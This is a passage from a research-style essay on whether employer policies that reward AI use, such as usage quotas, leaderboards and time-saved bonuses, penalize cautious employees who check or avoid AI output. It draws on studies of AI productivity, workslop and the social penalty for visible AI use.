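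An executive who replaces human checkers with an AI system could benefit in the same way. He can show the savings within a year and may be working elsewhere when the errors surface. Top executives have become more likely to change companies. Acharya and colleagues cite research in which 70% of leading American executives between 1940 and 1967 had spent their whole careers at one company, compared with 30% between 1990 and 2003.

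### How employers can reward caution

An employer can find out who is careless by comparing a random sample of each analyst's figures with the records. This will reveal the small errors that Ben lets through long before one of them costs 1,000. The method works if small and large errors have the same cause, as they probably do when an analyst isn't checking the figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully.

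Managers can also reward judgement that they cannot count. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much accounting research since Kerr for reducing reward systems to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. A supervisor who reads Ana's reports and discusses them with her knows things that a count of reports can't show. Weak incentives are normal inside firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit incentive on sales or profit. But a fixed salary protects checking only if promotion doesn't depend on output, because giving the next senior post to the analyst with the most reports rewards output just as a bonus would.

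Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another, with strong incentives only in the first. The insurer could pay Ben by the report for drafting and give Ana a salary for checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that this division may be impossible where a worker can always work faster by giving less attention to detail. Dividing the work may also leave Ana in a staff post, from which few people reach the top.

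Some reward systems encourage too much caution. Kerr pointed out that doctors risk a lawsuit if they declare a sick patient healthy but seldom get into trouble for declaring a healthy patient sick, so they have reason to treat people who don't need treatment. Holmstrom and Milgrom found similarly that contractors who own their equipment may use it too cautiously or spend too much time maintaining it unless they also have strong incentives to produce. Caution is most likely to go unrewarded when the careful person bears the burden of it and someone else would have suffered the harm.

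A reputation for reliability can make caution profitable, because clients who have suffered from bad reports will pay more for good ones. But a small firm's clients face the same difficulty as its managers. If the firm employs five fast people, it will most likely go three years without an error, and its record will look as good as a careful rival's. A liability insurer is in a better position because it sees many firms at once. If it covered 1,000 such firms, it would see about 100 errors a year and could charge each firm 20 per employee in advance. Each firm would then pay for its rare errors every year, and the extra output of its fast employees would no longer cover the cost.

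## What do employers reward when they adopt AI?

A manager who counts reports can undervalue a careful analyst even if the employer has no policy on AI. In 2025 and 2026, several large employers made employees' use of AI a factor in reviews, pay or promotion. Some reward the amount of use, measured in log-ins, queries or tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter their systems. Others reward the results employees achieve with AI, or their skill in using it. Ana has an AI system draft every report before she checks it, so a rule that rewards regular use may not harm her.

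These employers are not typical. *If you want to get promoted* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 in which only 38% of companies reported integrating AI to improve productivity, efficiency and quality. Executives have described some of the policies in public, but other policies are known only from leaked memos and anonymous employees.

### Rewards for using AI often

Accenture's promotion rule is the best-documented example. In February 2026 the consulting company told associate directors and senior managers that it would consider only regular users of its AI tools for leadership posts, and it began monitoring some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The details come from an internal email reported by the Financial Times and described in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026). Use of the tools was to be "a visible input to talent discussions"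 that summer. The rule exempts staff in 12 European countries, employees working on US federal contracts, and some joint ventures.

Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, confirmed the rule on a podcast in March. She said anyone who wants promotion has "got to do the things that we do". She compared the rule to requiring staff to use a computer, and said employees had had three years to get used to the technology. In September 2025, she had said Accenture would be "exiting" people it could not retrain in the skills it needed, so its policy affects who leaves as well as who gets promoted.

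The evidence from JPMorgan is weaker. TechForge's *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that the bank's managers track how often its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists use AI tools. Internal systems label some of them "light users" and others "heavy users". The report says only that AI use may influence performance reviews, so it is unconfirmed whether the labels affect anyone's rating.

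Employees who use AI less are not necessarily more cautious. Munis (2026), in *‘I’m not going to force you’*, cites a global survey by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI for some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer.

### Leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

Ranking staff by how much AI they use is riskier for careful users than setting a minimum, because a ranking has no level of use that counts as enough. Amazon and Meta both had internal leaderboards in the spring of 2026, and both were gone by the end of May.

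Amazon's internal leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's platform for writing software with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, which drove up Amazon's computing costs. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

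Accounts differ on whether KiroRank was company policy. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) presents it as an official scheme, introduced alongside a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI tools every week. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, said employees built it as a trial project and the company never approved it. Amazon also said that it monitors token use to understand costs, but does not require teams to use AI tools or treat usage as a performance metric. Amazon could have set the 80% target for developers as a group without using it to rate individuals.

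Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff their token counts would not affect reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching anyway. The board could therefore have changed how people worked without affecting anyone's rating, which would be adaptation, not selection. However, Burleigh reports that Amazon's home-security business, Ring, has since 2025 required employees applying for promotion to explain how they use AI.

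At Meta, an employee built a board called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, ranked in the top 250. Bosworth nevertheless defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. One engineer, chosen because he was the best, is weak evidence of what an average employee would gain by using more.

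Employers may stop rewarding heavy AI use because of its cost before they stop out of concern for careful staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year. An employer with little AI budget left has some reason to prefer people who use fewer tokens.

### A target of 200 queries a month

Press reports show that some employees inflate their AI use, but not how many. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, could measure this because a large Chinese medical-device company gave them the text and time of every query its employees sent to an internal AI assistant. The company, which they call MedTech Corp, opened the assistant to all non-production staff on 1 March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead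 of 40 to 60.

By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had sent it even one query. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all 5,000 or so non-production employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and anyone who missed it repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

First-time use surged after the order. By the end of April, 46% of employees had tried the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1% had. About four in ten had still never used it, despite the threat of a fine. The logs don't record whether they distrusted the assistant, had no use for it or were busy.

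Employees who did use the assistant often aimed for the target. In months when an employee used it, 12% of the monthly query totals were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Each of the last few workdays of the month accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

Gong and colleagues also counted repeated and off-task queries. A query was repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month. They used a language model to identify queries unrelated to the employee's work, and its labels agreed closely with those of three human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. That figure would include repeats by careful users checking whether the answers matched, but these probably explain little of it, because repeats clustered near the monthly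 deadline and fell when the target was lowered.

After employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters cut the target to 100 in July. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as guidance. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more switched by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old target throughout. This confusion gave the researchers a comparison:

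effect of the lower target = change where the branch had switched − change where it still required 200

The comparison is fair only if outcomes at the two sets of branches would have changed in the same way without the switch. Their staff and earlier AI use were similar, none of the characteristics the researchers tested predicted when a branch would switch, and the main outcomes had moved in parallel beforehand.

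| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of cutting the target to 100 |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer (a 30% fall) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Other work-related queries | 2.7 fewer (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for salespeople only | 7% higher |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Queries rated most relevant to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month. Even employees who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory cut their repeated and off-task queries, so some of the padding had come from people who were interested in the tool.

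The sales result comes from a little over 500 people in eight branches, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Dropping any one branch made little difference. The data can't separate three possible reasons for the gain: salespeople spent less time filling the quota, asked better questions, or no longer had to rush through queries when they should have been closing sales at the end of the month.

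Gong and colleagues did not study caution, promotion or departures, so their results are not evidence of selection. Usage changed by almost the same amount among employees who stayed for the whole period as it did overall, so most of what they measured was adaptation. They also can't say how much of the rise in first-time use the original order caused, because the company imposed it on every branch at once and some employees would have tried the assistant anyway. They don't know whether employees acted on the assistant's answers, and the logs don't show whether employees checked them.

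Even so, the study suggests that a company that ranked its staff by number of queries would be ranking them partly by their willingness to pad that number. A modest minimum may also do careful users some good, if it leads people who have never tried a tool to base their doubts on experience. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article in which Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford University, says that required use can raise productivity at first but later leaves employees feeling devalued and looking for ways to comply superficially.

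### Rewards for results

Other employers say they care about what staff achieve with AI. Burleigh describes an internal Meta memo, first reported by Business Insider in 2025, that made "AI-driven impact" a "core expectation" from 2026. Employees would have to show that they had used AI to get results and built tools that improved productivity. Meta's spokesperson confirmed only that AI was a priority and that the company was focused on using it to help employees with their work, so the details of the criterion come from the memo.

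Niale Cleobury, KPMG's global AI workforce lead, told Bloomberg in 2025 that everyone's year-end objectives at the accounting firm would include what they were doing to bring AI into their work. KPMG also collects data on how staff use tools such as Microsoft Copilot. Reviewers may therefore have usage counts available when they judge whether someone met this objective, even though it is supposed to cover more than usage.

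The marketing software company Omnisend offers raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users. Munis reports that the company judges them on the time and money their AI use saves, tangible outcomes, and how widely colleagues adopt their methods. Measuring time saved could hurt Ana badly. Suppose an analyst without AI finishes five reports in a 40-hour week, or one every eight hours. Ana's six reports would have taken 48 hours without AI, so she saves 8 hours a week. Ben's nine would have taken 72, so he saves 32. Ben finishes one and a half times as many reports as Ana but is credited with saving four times as many hours.

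Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, does not reward employees for the time AI saves them. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), Tim Seamans, its vice-president for AI, says it rewards the value people create and how they rethink their work. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide results, and no target strictly requires AI. But Seamans also said that employees without an "AI-native mindset" would tend to fall short of expectations in their reviews, and that AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use. Managers who read those reports may still reward AI use, even if the official policy is to reward value.

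Duolingo dropped AI use as a criterion for assessing employees. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, had announced that the language-learning company would be "AI-first" and would include AI use in its assessments. Customers protested, some by deleting the app, and employees asked whether he wanted them to use AI for its own sake. A year later he said on a podcast that the company had backtracked. He said that doing the job as well as possible mattered most, and that where AI could not help, he was "not going to force you to do that". In some cases, he said, the company had been pushing something that did not fit, and code written by AI could be hard to debug. His public reversal after employees questioned the measure suggests that raising a concern can work.

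### Do AI skills help applicants?

Employers could also select against cautious users when hiring. The best recent evidence on hiring comes from Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, a study with funding from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. In August and September 2025, they showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and asked which candidate they would invite to interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer.

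Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being invited to interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. When recruiters chose between two otherwise equal candidates, one with an AI certificate from a technology company had a 62% chance of being invited, compared with 50% if recruiters had been indifferent. Candidates who claimed the skills without a certificate did nearly as well. The advantage was largest for software engineers and smallest for graphic designers, and 44% of recruiters hiring designers expressed negative views of AI skills.

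Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly favoured AI-skilled candidates much more strongly than those who rarely used it. For software engineering jobs, they chose these candidates almost 75% of the time. If an employer promotes its heaviest AI users and then has them choose recruits, the preference for AI skills could reinforce itself, much as Schneider's theory would predict.

Employers filling real vacancies may reward AI skills less than recruiters' choices in surveys suggest. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications for entry-level vacancies in Britain, roughly half of them listing AI skills. Employers offered interviews to about 9% of the applicants with AI skills and 7% of those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI skills appeared to help in marketing and engineering but not in finance, logistics or information technology.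 Firpo and colleagues later showed the same CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, who expected the candidates with AI skills to get more interviews.

Firpo and colleagues sent their applications in 2021, however, before ChatGPT, when the skills in question included machine learning and IBM's Watson software. Their experiment could also have missed a real advantage of less than about four percentage points. Researchers in Hong Kong, Britain and the United States registered another experiment, *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, to run from February to August 2026. It also uses invented applications and could give a more current answer.

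Job adverts show a pattern similar to the survey's. Stephany and colleagues cite research in which employers advertised about 20% more pay when they asked for AI skills than in comparable adverts. The skills may not explain the whole difference, because the people who get those jobs may have other valuable abilities and the employers may differ too.

None of this shows that employers screen applicants for enthusiasm. The invented CVs mentioned automated reporting, prompt writing and AI-assisted debugging, which a careful analyst might also list. Neither experiment varied whether candidates checked AI output or had doubts about it. The results suggest that avoiding AI may make it harder to get an interview, but Ana uses it every day and could claim the same skills as Ben.

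### Which policies would penalize a careful user?

The answer depends on how a person is cautious. Suppose Ana checks everything the AI system drafts, while her colleague Nora uses it for routine claims but writes the difficult reports herself because she doesn't trust it with them. Both are cautious, but most of these policies would treat them differently.

| What the employer rewards | Ana, who checks AI drafts | Nora, who writes difficult reports herself |
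|---|---|---|
| Regular log-ins, as at Accenture | No penalty | No penalty if she uses AI for routine work |
| A minimum number of queries, as at MedTech | None if she normally reaches it | May have to pad her use or pay a fine |
| A high rank for AI use, as on KiroRank | Likely, because checking takes time from prompting | Likely |
| Time saved with AI, as at Omnisend | Heavy | Heavy |
| Results achieved with AI, as at Meta | Depends on whether accuracy counts | Likely, because her best work may not qualify |
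| Doing the job well, as at Duolingo now | Depends on whether accuracy counts | Depends on whether accuracy counts |
| AI certificates, as at Mimecast | No penalty | No penalty |

The entries for KiroRank depend on managers having used the ranking in reviews, which Amazon denies. Along with its certificates, Mimecast gives managers reports on each employee's AI use, which could count against Nora.

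A minimum usage requirement does far less damage than a ranking. Ana can meet a requirement of 100 queries a month through her ordinary work, and Ben then gains no advantage over her by sending 500. Nora can meet it by asking questions she doesn't need answered. That wastes her time, but she keeps her job without giving up her doubts. The kind of padding that Gong and colleagues found may therefore protect some cautious users from being selected against.

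Duolingo's current rule looks safest for Ana and Nora, but only if someone also checks the quality of the work. Otherwise they will still seem slower than Ben and no more accurate.

These measures all track use or results, and none directly tracks whether staff raise concerns. A policy could therefore disadvantage cautious users without affecting someone who raises concerns but uses AI all day.

A researcher with access to Accenture's records could test whether its rule affects promotion by comparing how often light users of AI were promoted before and after the rule, both in the countries where it applies and in the 12 that are exempt. Gong and colleagues compared branches in the same way. If light users' chances fell only where the rule applies, the rule would be the likely cause. The researcher would then need to find out which of those light users had avoided AI because they doubted its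 output, and whether avoiding AI improved their work.

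## Do cautious AI users do better or worse work?

If cautious users produce less of value than their colleagues, an employer that promotes fewer of them is choosing on merit. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis because it means cautious staff could fall behind without anything having gone wrong. The objection fails if their checking prevents losses that their ratings don't count.

Suppose each of the insurer's reports is worth $300 before anyone counts the cost of errors in it. Ana checks six a week and Ben sends nine unchecked. Whether Ana's work is worth as much as Ben's depends on the average loss from errors in an unchecked report, and on q, the share of those errors that she catches:

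break-even loss per unchecked report = value of a report / (1 + 2q)

If Ana catches every error, she and Ben are equally valuable when errors cost an average of $100 per report, or $150 if she catches half. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, each error must therefore cost at least $2,000 to justify her pace, or $3,000 if she catches half.

When colleagues fix Ben's mistakes, the employer pays for their time. Ben's rating leaves out that expense, so it is wrong by the employer's own standard. If clients bear the loss instead, the employer may profit from preferring Ben.

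### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on AI and the quality of office work. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it. The firm helped design the tasks and collected the data, and Harvard Business School funded the research. *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026.

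About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders scored their answers at 5.7 out of 10, or 5.9 with training, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. Consultants who avoided AI on these tasks would therefore have worked more slowly and produced worse answers.

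The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 got it wrong when given the materials and instructions. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants were right, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and received training. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training evidently didn't teach people when to distrust the tool.

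Graders who did not know the correct answer also scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. AI raised these scores even when the recommendation was wrong. By the study's figures, wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for correct ones written without it. A manager who rated consultants on how well their arguments read would have ranked many of them wrongly.

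This was a single task, chosen to mislead the model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary work would mislead it. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 15.5% also got the task wrong. The model tested, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

### Developers, from slower to probably faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested newer models in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A developer who avoided AI on such work in early 2025 was probably right to, but a manager who relied on developers'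 own estimates would have concluded the opposite.

By the end of that year, the results had changed. METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Effect of AI on time taken | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
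| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later ranges include zero effect, but METR thinks the trial probably understated the gains because it lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

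In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR doubts even the lower figures. It recruited many respondents through its own contacts, and its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. But the difference between speed and value is plausible. A researcher can now spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that was never worth building before, and an employer that counts output will give her full credit for it.

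METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, is the most recent measurement, and it compares two models. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the effect of avoiding it. It suggests, though, that an employee who stays with an older model because she has learned its faults can fall well behind.

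Together, these results make it hard to defend avoiding AI altogether in programming. They provide much less evidence about checking AI's work, which most programmers are now expected to do. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

### Who repairs the unchecked work?

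When Ben sends out a faulty report, a colleague, rather than Ben, spends the time correcting it. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Forty percent had received workslop in the previous month, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each instance. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 16% came from managers or people above them. BetterUp estimated the cost at $186 a month per employee.

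That figure probably overstates what AI added, since people sent one another poor work before 2022. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reports that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than employees would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, AI accounts for about $31 of it. The figure also depends on recipients to judge which documents came from AI. In a later round of the survey, BetterUp found that 55% of Canadian desk workers admitted to having sent workslop, which partly supports those judgments.

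*The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a case study of what engineers' spending on AI measures, found a similar burden. Of 299 people who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Respondents separately estimated how much time their own AI tool saved or lost them, but those estimates exclude time spent on colleagues' material. Adding up everyone's savings would therefore overstate how much time the team had saved. Sixty-seven people described how their own use of AI had lost them time. About half mentioned wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned checking it. One said that checking could take more time than the tool had saved.

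In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to whoever received it. One complained about colleagues who attach a note asking the reader to verify AI-generated content: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" In *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, Southern (2026) reports that Tobi Lütke warned about people passing unreviewed AI output to colleagues. Shopify had earlier made reflexive use of AI a "baseline expectation" for all staff.

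In software, these problems often reach colleagues as code to review. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites findings from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that link AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability. He argues that teams lack the capacity to review and test code, so writing more of it adds to the load on already overloaded reviewers. The evidence on defects is weaker. *IACDM* (2026), which proposes a method for programming with AI, cites an industry analysis of 211 million changed lines of code as evidence of degradation, but that analysis measured changes in how developers put code together, not the number of faults.

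These sources establish that other people bear some of the burden of careless AI use. They don't show how much of that burden checking like Ana's would have prevented, because none of them compared the colleagues of careful users with those of careless ones. To find out, a team could record who sent each piece of work that needed repair.

### Avoiding AI, choosing when to use it, and checking it

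Nora keeps only the difficult reports for herself, and Ana checks what the system drafts, but some cautious employees avoid AI altogether. The experiments mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't, so the results apply to employees who avoid it and only indirectly to Nora and Ana.

| Comparison | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding AI or having access to it | Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Avoiders do worse on ordinary tasks and better on a misleading one |
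| Avoiding AI or having access to it | Becker and colleagues; METR | Avoiders are faster in early 2025 and probably slower by the end of the year |
| Using AI selectively or for everything | TFD, indirectly | AI saves more time on tasks where developers expect it to help |
| Checking AI output or sending it unchecked | None of these studies | Unknown |

The entry for selective use comes from *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data. TFD estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps. This modestly supports Nora's approach, but it doesn't show that she gains by writing the difficult reports herself, because AI might still save a little time on those.

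Nora's approach can also improve quality, but only if she knows which reports the AI will get wrong. The consultants often didn't know where the AI would fail, even though they were working in their own field. If Nora just keeps the reports that feel hard to her, she may give the AI one that looks easy but that it gets wrong, and spend her afternoon on one it would have handled well.

Ana's approach avoids that problem but depends on whether she can recognize a bad answer. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI's benefits depend on people being able to judge its output and to do the task without it. It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who points out that people usually know when their own writing is finished. A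 person checking someone else's draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, or where. Two analysts who each spend 15 hours a week checking could differ greatly in their value to the insurer.

The merit objection is therefore strong when applied to people who avoid AI in work it does well, but largely untested for people like Ana. An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give analysts the same AI system, randomly assign some of them to check every figure, and record how long the reports took and which errors got through. They would also have to track what happened after the analysts handed in the reports, because the disputed consequences arise at that stage.

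### As models improve, caution costs more

An employee who refuses to use AI today gives up far more than one who refused in 2023, when AI was a useful writing assistant. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which AI systems attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test began, and Fable 5, which is no longer the newest model, has since reached 15.8%.

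Better models also reduce the value of checking. If the share of the insurer's drafts with serious errors fell from 5% to 0.5%, each error would have to cost at least $20,000 to justify Ana's slower pace, even if she caught them all. Few claims reports carry that much risk. An analyst who still checked every figure out of habit would be less valuable than Ben, and a manager would be right to rate her lower.

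Refusing a reliable tool can also do harm. Suppose the insurer's analysts make a serious error in 4% of the reports they write by hand, while the AI system makes one in 1%. If Nora writes 100 difficult reports herself, about four claimants will be paid the wrong amount instead of one. She would think she was being careful, and nobody would trace the three extra errors to her decision not to use AI. Delay can do harm too, since a claimant may prefer a good report now to a perfect one a month later. More use isn't always better, and sales at the Chinese medical-device company rose when it lowered its target for queries. But making extra queries to meet a quota is different from using a reliable tool to do the work.

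This argument applies to some jobs more than others. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models are still weaker where success is hard to check automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In work like this, someone still has to judge the result, and a person who sends it on unread will often send inadequate work.

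### Are rare errors harder to catch?

Defenders of caution reply that errors can be harder to notice when a system is nearly always right. At an error rate of 5%, Ana would come across a serious error about every three weeks. At 0.5%, she would come across one about every 33 weeks, with roughly 200 sound reports in between. She would probably read the last of those reports less attentively than the first. None of the experiments above tested this, so any estimate of how quickly attention fades with current models is a guess.

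Ana's method may also miss the kind of errors that remain. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's newest model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result with the help of other AI systems and found no major errors. But when he asked the model why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said. It corrected such faults within minutes once he pointed them out, but it hadn't noticed any of them on its own. This is one professor's experience with one model. Still, Ana could check every figure in a report against the records and approve the report even though its conclusion didn't follow from the figures.

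The reply supports caution less than it first appears to. If people miss rare errors, q falls and human checking is less useful, which strengthens the case for Ben's pace on most reports. Ana also has a reason to stop checking everything and concentrate on the few claims where a mistake would be very damaging, checking that the conclusion makes sense as well as that the figures match. She would finish more reports and have more attention left for the important ones.

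The insurer could test how well this works by planting known errors in a few drafts and counting how many each analyst catches before the reports go out. It could then estimate q without waiting years for a real disaster, and tell analysts whose checking finds mistakes from those who are merely slow.

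## Are people also penalized for using AI?

Colleagues and evaluators sometimes think less of people who use AI, even where the employer rewards its use. If this happens often enough, cautious users could have an advantage, and selection against them would be weaker than one would expect from employers' policies. Most experiments on this question compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they are more relevant to Nora, who doesn't use AI for her difficult reports, than to Ana, who uses it every day and checks the results.

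### Workers use less AI when an evaluator can see it

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) provides the best evidence that people hold back from using AI for the sake of appearances. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories. For each image, workers chose a category, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

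The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second one at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. A third of the workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist would judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be at the same AI-assisted task, so workers had no obvious reason to refuse good advice.

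| Outcome | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible didn't become better at choosing when to switch. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate. When Almog simulated cancelling a random 14% of switches by workers whose AI use wasn't visible, their gains from AI fell to almost exactly the level of the visible group's.

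The last row is the source of Almog's estimate that visibility prevented one in four potentially successful collaborations between a worker and the AI. This estimate is less certain than the fall in average accuracy, because the gap between about 37 of 150 workers and about 55 of 299 could be due to chance.

To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Only 11.9% chose confidence when the feedback would not mention AI, compared with 25.8% when they expected it to show whether they had used AI more than average. An evaluator could see each time they gave up their own answer for the AI's, and they worried that this looked like self-doubt. Some self-doubt was sensible, though, because their first answers were right only 55% of the time.

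Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their good records on Upwork. They held back from using AI just as much as the other half. Almog reports that some said the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet those expectations by using less AI.

Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another's records, and paid them more if the people they rated highly did well. They still marked down three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. Almog's model shows how such a penalty changes a worker's decision:

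switch if confidence in own answer < AI's accuracy − expected penalty for switching

Without a penalty, a worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If each switch is penalized about a third as much as a wrong answer, she should switch only when she is less than about 50% sure. The workers' behaviour changed less than that, since when the AI disagreed with them, they switched 56% of the time with the penalty and 64% without it.

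These workers would look cautious in a usage log, although they had no more doubts about the AI than anyone else. Almog assigned them to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups comes from workers adapting their behavior rather than from selection.

### What people infer from AI use

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work, and those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier and less competent. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent, regardless of the employee's sex, age or occupation.

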